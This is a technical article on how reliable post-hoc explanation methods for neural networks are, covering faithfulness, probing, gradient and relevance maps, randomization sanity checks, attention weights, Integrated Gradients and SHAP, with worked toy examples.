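# Reliability of post-hoc explanation methods for neural networks

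## What a post-hoc explanation claims, and what would make it reliable

A post-hoc explanation of a neural network is an account of why the network gave a certain output or what its internal states contain, produced by a separate procedure after training. It can be a heat map laid over a chest X-ray, a list of scores for the items in a loan application, or a paragraph of English describing one internal state of a language model. Doctors, regulators, scientists and the companies that build the models have reasons to want one, because the full record of how a network processes an input is a list of numbers too long for anyone to follow. The procedures are easy to run and almost always return something, but it is much harder to establish whether what they return is true of the network.

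### A network and its parts

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$. The parameters $\theta$ are numbers set during training. By this definition, a neural network differs from Newton's law of gravity mainly in size. Each number in $x$ is an input feature, such as the brightness of one pixel or a patient's age.

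A network computes its function in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's output, so that $f(x) = g_L(\ldots g_2(g_1(x)))$. A layer's activation is the list it computes for a given input, and its latent space is the space containing all such lists. If the list has 4,000 numbers, the latent space has 4,000 dimensions and each activation is a point in it. Anyone with access to the network can read an activation exactly. They can also change it and run the remaining layers on the changed version, which is called an intervention. The gradient gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly.

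A toy network small enough to check by hand illustrates all of this. It has two input features, $t$ and $a$, which measure how far a patient's temperature and age are from the average. Its hidden layer holds two numbers, $h_1 = t + a$ and $h_2 = t - a$, and its output is their sum, $2t$. (Real networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, which the toy leaves out.) A patient with $t = 3$ and $a = 5$ produces the activation $(8, -2)$ and the output 6. The gradient is 2 for temperature and 0 for age.

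### Which question a method answers

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts methods by the kind of evidence they provide. Input attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. Probing trains a small separate model (the probe) to predict some property from an activation, which shows what information the activation contains. Mechanistic methods look for the computation that produces the output and rely on interventions to support their findings. On the toy network, the three give different results. Attribution gives age a score of zero, a probe easily finds age in the hidden layer, and an intervention shows that only the sum $h_1 + h_2$ reaches the output. All three results are correct, but they answer different questions, and problems arise when someone treats the answer to one as the answer to another.

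Other explanations trace an output to the training examples that shaped it, or rely on the reasons a language model writes for its own answer.

Instead of explaining a finished network, researchers can build a model that is readable from the start, such as a short decision tree or a network that must route its computation through concepts a person has named. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be tested. They point to attention weights, which some researchers had taken for a built-in explanation of language models until others cast doubt on them.

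### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, engineers might attach a component to a classifier to write a justification for each decision, and train that component on justifications that people wrote. The component would learn to produce text that people find sensible, but nothing in its training would make the text reflect the classifier's computation.

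In the worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real reasoning. A less convincing explanation might have made the judge more cautious.

Human ratings are not a reliable test of an explanation's faithfulness, because raters would need to understand the model already, in which case they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's work does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misreports what the model relied on.

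They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation, so it must lose something, and a determined critic will always find inputs where it disagrees with the model. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for similar inputs. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that the most faithful explanation is a complete description of the model, which nobody can take in, and that every step towards making it understandable loses detail. For the toy network, the six words "the output is twice the temperature" give every output exactly, but no explanation that short can do the same for a large network.

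### Decodable and used

In the toy network, half the difference between the two hidden numbers is $(8 - (-2))/2 = 5$, which is the patient's age score. The same calculation works for every patient, so a probe for age would score perfectly. Yet age does not affect the output. If we replace the activation with that of a patient who has the same temperature but an age score of 1, the hidden layer holds $(4, 2)$, which still adds up to 6. Age is decodable from this layer, meaning that another model can read it there, but the network does not use it. Switching off one hidden number at a time would not reveal this, because each number affects the output and the unused information lies in the difference between them, which is a direction in latent space.

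Trained networks can encode information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences. For a network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy after the past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training on the same amount of data, where guessing gives 50%. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense for the same kind of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is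 still above chance. In artificial tasks, networks even encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

Those were small recurrent networks, but the point does not depend on the architecture, and later work on language models assumes it. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), for instance, treats probe accuracy only as a measure of decodability and draws no causal conclusion from it. Showing that a model uses the decoded information requires an intervention. Even then, the intervention shows use only for a particular output, since a fact held in a language model may have no effect on the next word but determine the one after it.

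### How much of an activation survives

Some methods rebuild an activation from their own account of it, and for these there is a score that needs nobody's opinion. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn an activation into a short text and then turn the text back into an activation. Either way, one can compare the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ with the original $h$ and compute the fraction of variance explained:

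$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many inputs. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report 0.6 to 0.8 for their texts. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.83 for sparse autoencoders trained separately on four small language models. These figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and layers.

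A reconstruction can score high and still lose the information that determines the output. Suppose that among the toy network's patients age has three times the variance of temperature. A method that rebuilds each activation from age alone, using the average temperature for every patient, makes an error of $2\,\mathrm{var}(t)$ out of a total of $2\,\mathrm{var}(t) + 2\,\mathrm{var}(a)$. It scores 0.75 but discards temperature, the only variable the output depends on. One remedy is to put the rebuilt activation back into the network and measure how much the output changes, as Ognev and colleagues do alongside their reconstruction scores. The age-only reconstruction would fail that test because it gives every patient the same output.

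### Why there is usually nothing to check against

Every weight and activation in a neural network can be inspected, but post-hoc explanations still lack a ground truth, because nobody has an independent account of what those numbers mean in human terms to check an explanation against. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into it when they tried to read from a Claude model's activations whether it believed it was being tested. The model's underlying beliefs are unobservable, so they wrote inputs that should make such a belief more or less likely and checked that the measurement moved accordingly.

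Schuster and Boge require that different explanation methods agree, but methods can agree for bad reasons, so they also ask that each method give different explanations for models that differ. They concede that consistency still does not ensure correctness.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, prefer to test explanations on artificial data whose structure determines the right answer. They judge an explanation against the data as well as the model. In one of their examples, $Y$ is the quantity to predict, $X_2$ is a nuisance variable unrelated to $Y$, and the instrument records $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best possible model adds its two inputs, since $X_1 + X_2 = Y$, and it never makes an error. An attribution that reports equal weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ is faithful to that model, but a reader who concludes from it that $X_2$ is related to $Y$ is wrong.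 The same problem can arise in medicine with a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model may need the patient's age to correct the reading, and age then gets a high score.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a network to learn about the phenomenon it predicts, such as a disease, an earthquake, or a brain. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a network that predicts perfectly does not guarantee a correct description of the phenomenon. Reliability compares the model's outputs with the phenomenon's outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison includes the phenomenon's inner workings, so neither can detect a mismatch with them, however strict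 the comparison is.

In a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, heat maps showed that networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Swapping those markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps were faithful on this point. But the markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Nothing in the maps distinguished a marker from a patch of diseased lung. Telling them apart required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look at.

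Suppose the false cue always tracks the diagnosis. Oh and Jin use the example of how staff position a patient for the image, part of which kept a steady relation to the diagnosis in both of that study's datasets. If the relation held everywhere, a network that relied on positioning and a network that relied on the lungs would make the same predictions for every patient anyone could collect, so more data of the same sort would not distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but by assumption that patient never turns up. Someone has to produce the case by editing an image, or find a ward that images everyone in the same position, and both require knowledge about the disease that the network and its explanation do not supply.

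The gap remains even without false cues. The toy network computes $2t$ by adding $t + a$ and $t - a$, but another network could compute $t + t$ without using age. The two networks would give the same output for every input. This refutes an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If nature works like one of these networks, a scientist who has that network has a true explanation of nature only by luck, since a scientist with the other network would have a false explanation based on the same evidence.

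Scientists face the same problem, since data never single out a theory, and they manage anyway, often by preferring the simpler one. But that preference is itself a premise from outside the two checks, and nobody picks a network with billions of parameters for its simplicity. A better response is to build known causal structure into the network, so that it has to follow the same steps as the phenomenon. Oh and Jin grant that a faithful explanation would then describe the phenomenon correctly. But it would describe what the designers had put in, and below the level of detail they specified, the network could still carry out each step in any way that fit the data.

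The argument does not apply to prediction, where a good track record is reason enough to believe an output. Nor does it apply to questions about the network itself, which are the kind a safety auditor usually asks. Faithfulness is the check that matters for those questions, because the network is the phenomenon being studied.

For the scientist, the missing premise has to come from another source, such as independent theory, evidence from comparable systems whose workings are already known, or an experiment on the phenomenon. Gambhir and colleagues, writing about physics, similarly conclude that connecting a model's behaviour to causes or physical principles requires inputs from beyond the model. The finding that a network relies on some feature is only a fact about the network until such support makes it a serious hypothesis about how the phenomenon could work. Oh and Jin leave open what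 it would take to show that the phenomenon does work that way. An experiment can at least rule a hypothesis out. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, altering $X_2$ in the world would leave $Y$ unchanged.

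## Gradient, relevance and attention maps

The most familiar post-hoc explanation of an image classifier is a heat map of pixel attributions. Most of these maps come from a backward pass. The network first computes a score $S(x)$ for a class, such as "cat". A procedure then works back from that score through the layers to the pixels, assigning a number to every unit. Some of the methods differ by a single operation. They are also fast. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which compares many of them, reports 0.02 seconds for one gradient map of a modern image model.

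### The gradient and its variants

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made maps from the plain gradient of the class score:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The gradient of a linear model $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$ is the weight vector $w$ at every input, so it describes the whole model except the constant $b$. For a deep network, the gradient gives only the slope at one input. Using it to explain which features mattered assumes that the network is close to linear between that input and the alternative being considered, for example between a photograph of a cat and the same photograph with the cat removed.

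The gradient can be zero even for a feature that accounts for the whole output. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, where $x$ measures how much evidence for a cat an image contains, and suppose $x = 2$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the evidence accounts for the whole output. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0. This problem, called saturation, is likely wherever an input contains more evidence than the output requires.

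A common variant multiplies each gradient by its input:

$$E_{\text{grad}\times\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature. For a linear model, this gives the terms $w_i x_i$, which add up to the output minus $b$. At $x = 2$ the product is $2 \times 0 = 0$, so it does not fix saturation there, although researchers have recommended it for that purpose. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, gives 1 at the same point if the baseline is 0. Using the product also means treating zero as "absent", because a pixel with the value zero always scores zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

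Gradients of deep networks fluctuate sharply between neighbouring inputs, which makes the maps look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the maps of $N$ noisy copies of the input:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{E(x + g_1) + \cdots + E(x + g_N)}{N}$$

Each $g$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any gradient-based map can serve as $E$. The method assumes that the network's behaviour on noisy copies is informative about its behaviour on the original. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) gives noise and saturation as the two problems that motivated the method, but it does little to fix saturation in the example. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) gives the recommended noise level as 10 to 20% of the range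 of pixel values. If $x$ ranges from 0 to 2, $\sigma$ can be at most 0.4. Only about 0.6% of the noisy copies then fall below 1, where the slope is not zero, so the score rises from 0 to 0.006.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Most image networks apply the function $\max(0, z)$, known as ReLU, between layers. When an ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU, it survives only if the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation adds the condition that the signal coming back must be positive:

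$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[h > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0]\; R_{\text{above}}$$

Here $h$ is the unit's activation, and each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The resulting maps have crisp outlines. But the method assumes that contributions through units that lower the score do not matter, and after this change the result is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes.

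Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, whose activation consists of several grids $A^k$, each responding to some pattern at each location. It weights every grid by its average gradient and adds them up:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the grid measures 7 by 7, so a map of 49 cells is stretched over the whole image. Grad-CAM assumes that the layers above the grid are close to linear. In ResNet-50 they are exactly linear, because they consist of only an average and one linear layer. Grad-CAM also makes a weaker assumption, that each cell is evidence about the patch of image beneath it, although the earlier layers may have brought in information from much further away. For finer detail, Guided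 Grad-CAM multiplies the map by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output value instead of the slope and divide it among the units that produced it. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes it down to each unit $i$ below in proportion to what $i$ contributed:

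$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The $a_i$ are activations and the $w_{ij}$ are weights. Apart from what the constants in each layer (the biases) absorb, the pixels' relevances add up to the output. The rule assumes that proportional shares are the right way to divide credit at every unit, as they would be in a linear model. Since the denominator can come close to zero and make the shares explode, the common $\varepsilon$-rule adds a small number to it. The $\alpha\beta$-rule separates the contributions that raised a unit's value from those that lowered it:

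$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^+} - \beta\,\frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^-}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The superscripts denote the magnitudes of the positive and negative parts, and any bias is added to the denominator sum for its sign. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions count.

On networks built from ReLUs, linear layers and max-pooling, the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, point out. It therefore fails on saturation too. The other rules need not, but what they return depends on how the network happens to be wired. For $x \geq 0$, one can build $\min(x, 1)$ either as $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$ or as $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. At $x = 2$ the methods give these scores:

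| Method | $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$ | $1 - \max(0,1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.4$ | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 0 |

In the second network, the bias receives all the relevance because the hidden unit is off. At $x = 0.5$ in the same network, the output rises one for one with $x$, but Guided Backpropagation returns 0 because it blocks the signal through a hidden unit with a negative weight.

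Two networks with the same outputs may not need the same explanation. If faithfulness means agreement with the computation, networks that compute those outputs differently could have different maps. But someone who asks how much $x$ contributed to the output probably doesn't expect the answer to switch between everything and nothing when the formula is rewritten in an equivalent form.

Sixt and colleagues found a more serious problem with counting only positive contributions. Each layer's shares then form a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Suppose that in a stack of two-unit layers, every unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other unit in that layer. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the split three layers later is 0.504 to 0.496, and starting on the second unit only reverses those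 numbers. The result barely depends on the starting point, which is what distinguishes one class from another. Sixt and colleagues proved that under mild conditions such a product converges to a matrix that sends every input in the same direction, so the last layers can change only the overall scale of the map.

Sixt and colleagues then measured this on a small network, on ResNet-50 and on VGG-16, an older classifier, using 200 images. They ran the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and compared the directions of the two resulting vectors. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for almost every method with modified backward rules, including the popular $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ setting. The exceptions were basic LRP and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule produced nearly the same map for VGG-16's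 "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" classes. Sixt and colleagues suspect that few people noticed the problem because the standard test images show one object each, and because a strange map is easy to blame on the network.

Practitioners often mix the rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the $\varepsilon$-rule for the final classification layer and the $\alpha\beta$-rule for the convolutional layers below. When Sixt and colleagues tried a similar mixture on VGG-16, the final layers could brighten or dim whole regions of the map but could not change which details stood out within a region.

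### Shifting the input

The toy network from the previous section outputs $2t$, where $t$ is the temperature's deviation from an average of 37 degrees Celsius. If the input were the temperature $T$ itself, the network would have to compute $2T - 74$ to give the same outputs. For a patient three degrees above average, both versions output 6, but gradient times input is $2 \times 3 = 6$ for the first and $2 \times 40 = 80$ for the second.

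*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks that recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The first has three layers of 1,024 units and takes pixel values from 0 to 1. The second takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and its first-layer biases are corrected to match, using $b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$, where $m$ is the shift. The two networks therefore have the same activations, gradients and outputs for each image, and both are 98.3% accurate.

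The gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same. Gradient times input and LRP produced different maps for the two networks, and SmoothGrad maps changed whenever those of its underlying method did. Whether the Integrated Gradients maps changed depended on the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a non-uniform shift to make the gradient times input map for a chosen digit look like a hand-drawn cat.

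Gradient times input can be defended as a comparison of the input with zero, which the shift moved. The value of 80 is then a correct comparison with a patient whose temperature is 0 °C, but no doctor would think of that comparison, and the map does not show it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on choices such as what to compare the input with, and they propose a checklist for reporting them. Normalizing the data in a fixed way prevents the problem for constant shifts, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it does not do so for every transformation. Passing the shift test is also weak evidence that a method is reliable, because the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass just by depending on the weights and on which units are active.

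### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on anything the network has learned. In their parameter test, they replaced trained weights with random numbers, both cumulatively from the output layer to the input and one layer at a time, and recomputed the map for the same image. A map that stays the same after the weights are replaced cannot help anyone find a fault in the trained weights.

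In their label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it was more than 95% accurate on those images. Because the labels were random, the network could only memorize them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on true or shuffled diagnoses, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

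For the parameter test they used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also used small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. These small networks served for the label test too. They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the pixel scores with their signs (Spearman correlation)
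- the rank correlation of the scores' absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions in the two maps (HOG)

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, since their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized and when it was trained on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed as the weights were randomized, and Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit when the network was trained on shuffled labels.

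For gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the other measures stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several more blocks were randomized. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same persistent outline on another network, VGG-19. The outline persists because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, and the product of an image and random numbers still looks like the image, particularly if most of the image is black.

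Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical image filter that needs no model. They showed how a network with a single convolutional layer and a 3-by-3 filter can act as one. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a flat region and changes at an edge, so the gradient map shows outlines even when the weights are random. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird on a map for "bird" will probably think the map is a good explanation.

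Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the original paper's code had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized. In their own run, however, the Guided Backpropagation map still didn't change when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16, which distinguishes between classes. The failure is therefore real but limited to the later layers, whereas the original paper reported it for the whole network.

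### Replies to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map should highlight the digit. The map for a random network that responds to any bright shape will highlight it too, and the two maps will match even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where a correct map had to differ from a random network's. In one, they added a shape to some of the digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for random networks.

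This shows that Guided Backpropagation maps can depend on training, but it is compatible with the finding about the last layer, because training on a new task presumably changes the early layers too. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that maps from methods that multiply by the input kept the picture's structure after an image network was randomized, but lost nearly all similarity to the original maps after BERT, a language model, was randomized. A word's score is the sum of the products over all the numbers that represent it, and positive and negative terms cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users compute their maps with and without the multiplication and compare them.

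Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticize both the order of randomization and the similarity measure. Five of them had helped to introduce LRP, so they had a stake, but their arguments can be checked independently. Randomizing from the top leaves a trained lower part $\phi$ under a random upper part $g$, so the network computes $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization. When they randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, a lake surface and a lawn stayed irrelevant, as they should. In networks such as ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carry signals around the random weights, and the network's scores for the 1,000 classes can remain clearly correlated with the original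 ones, in which case a map that changed completely would be wrong.

Their objection to SSIM is mathematical. One of its factors, for a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is tiny, which the test counts as a large change and hence a good result. Gradients in ReLU networks do resemble noise, so part of their success may come from this. In tests that cover parts of the image and watch the output, Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient.

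These arguments explain why a good map might change only partly, but not why a map should be nearly identical for a cat and a spaniel. Tests that cover parts of the image may also miss this failure, because when a photograph shows one object, a method can do fairly well by finding that object, regardless of how the network processed it.

Recent results vary widely with the network and the similarity measure. *Playing the Network Backward* compares maps for 565 images before and after randomizing all convolutional and nearly all linear layers. On VGG-16, the rank correlation of absolute scores was 0.013 for the gradient, −0.007 for Grad-CAM and 0.341 for LRP with the $\varepsilon$-rule. The gradient's value was higher on ResNet-50, at 0.148. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the $\alpha\beta$-rule had the highest value of any method, 0.454. KernelSHAP, which scores whole patches of the image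 by removing them, had a rank correlation of 0.075 on VGG-16 but a similarity of 0.868 when edge directions were compared. Because its patches follow the edges in the picture, it would fail the test by edge directions even though it would pass by rank correlation.

*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the routes by which relevance travels backward through the units. After randomization, these routes differed about as much as they do between two unrelated random networks, even where the maps stayed similar. The dependence on the weights is lost when the routes are added up into pixel scores, and the user sees only those scores.

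SmoothGrad did well on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 in that comparison. But *FedXCrop* (2026), which diagnoses crop diseases from leaf photographs, found that its SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the classifier on top was randomized, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The sample was only 40 images, and SmoothGrad's correlation did fall to about 0.26 once the whole network was randomized. A good result on a benchmark network is therefore weak evidence about a different network, and repeating the test takes little effort.

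Passing shows that the map depends on the randomized weights, at least for the network and images tested, so the method is not just an image filter. It does not show that the map depends on the weights in the right way, since a program that drew static from a random number generator seeded with the weights would also pass. Failing is more informative if a correct map would have had to change, because the method's map then cannot be used to debug the randomized layers. Yona and Greenfeld accept that principle and doubt only that it separates the existing methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as one diagnostic among several.

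### Attention weights

A transformer updates its vector for each word by taking a weighted average over the vectors of other words, and the weights, called attention, look like a map of which words the model used. Jain and Wallace disputed this reading in 2019 by constructing substantially different attention weights that left the predictions almost unchanged, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) recounts. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one input at a time, which does not show that a trained model would ever produce them, and that the existence of another possible explanation does not make the first one false. The reply is right about faithfulness, because the weights a model used are part of how it reached its output, but they are only part. A word with an attention weight of 0.9 adds nothing to the average if its vector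 is zero, and by the later layers each vector already mixes information from many words. Research has since moved from the general question of whether attention is an explanation to narrower ones. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, tests whether a model's reliability shows in where it attends or in its hidden states. Several recent versions of LRP for transformers use attention as one part of an attribution, treating the weights as fixed and tracing relevance through the vectors being averaged. The resulting map explains the output given the attention weights, but not why the model attended where it did. AttnLRP, a version from 2024, also propagates relevance through the calculation of the weights.

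## Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Gradient times input always compares the input with zero, regardless of what zero means in the data. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most common attribution methods, require the user to choose a baseline for the comparison, which is either a single reference input $x'$ or a distribution $\mu$ of inputs. Each method then takes the difference between the output for $x$ and the output for the baseline, and divides it among the features. Both methods provably satisfy a set of axioms, which is much of their appeal in a field with little ground truth, but the axioms guarantee less than many users have assumed.

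### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move from the baseline to the input in a straight line and average the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from $x'$ to $x$. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the line is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the gradient for feature $i$. Integrating that rate gives the total change, so the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

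In the saturation example, $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 2$, where the gradient is 0. With a baseline of 0, the line passes through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 until $\alpha = 1/2$ and 0 after that, so its average is 1/2 and the score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. With a baseline of 1.5, the slope is 0 along the whole line, so the score is 0, which is also correct because the output is 1 at both ends.

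Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually came within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Users can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group earns among its members. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time, and record how much the output changes when feature $j$ arrives. The Shapley value of $j$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

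$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. In any order, the changes add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none, so the averages do too.

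A network cannot run on an input with a feature missing, so defining $v(S)$ requires choosing values for the absent features. The marginal definition draws these values from the baseline, regardless of the features that are present, and averages the outputs. The conditional definition averages only over inputs that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but approximated it with the marginal average, which most software uses.

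The choice between conditional and marginal SHAP matters when features are correlated. Suppose a network outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two are always equal in the data and average zero. For an input of $(4, 4)$, conditional SHAP gives each feature 2, because knowing $x_2$ is enough to predict the output. Marginal SHAP gives 4 and 0, which describes the network correctly. But it runs the network on inputs such as $(4, -1)$ that never occur in the data, and training does not ensure that the network behaves sensibly on them. The rest of this section uses the marginal definition.

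For a linear model, the formula reduces to $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which removes the shift problem from the previous section. For the network that computes $2T - 74$ from the temperature, the attribution at 40 degrees, with an average of 37, is $2 \times (40 - 37) = 6$. This is the same as for the version whose input is the deviation from the average.

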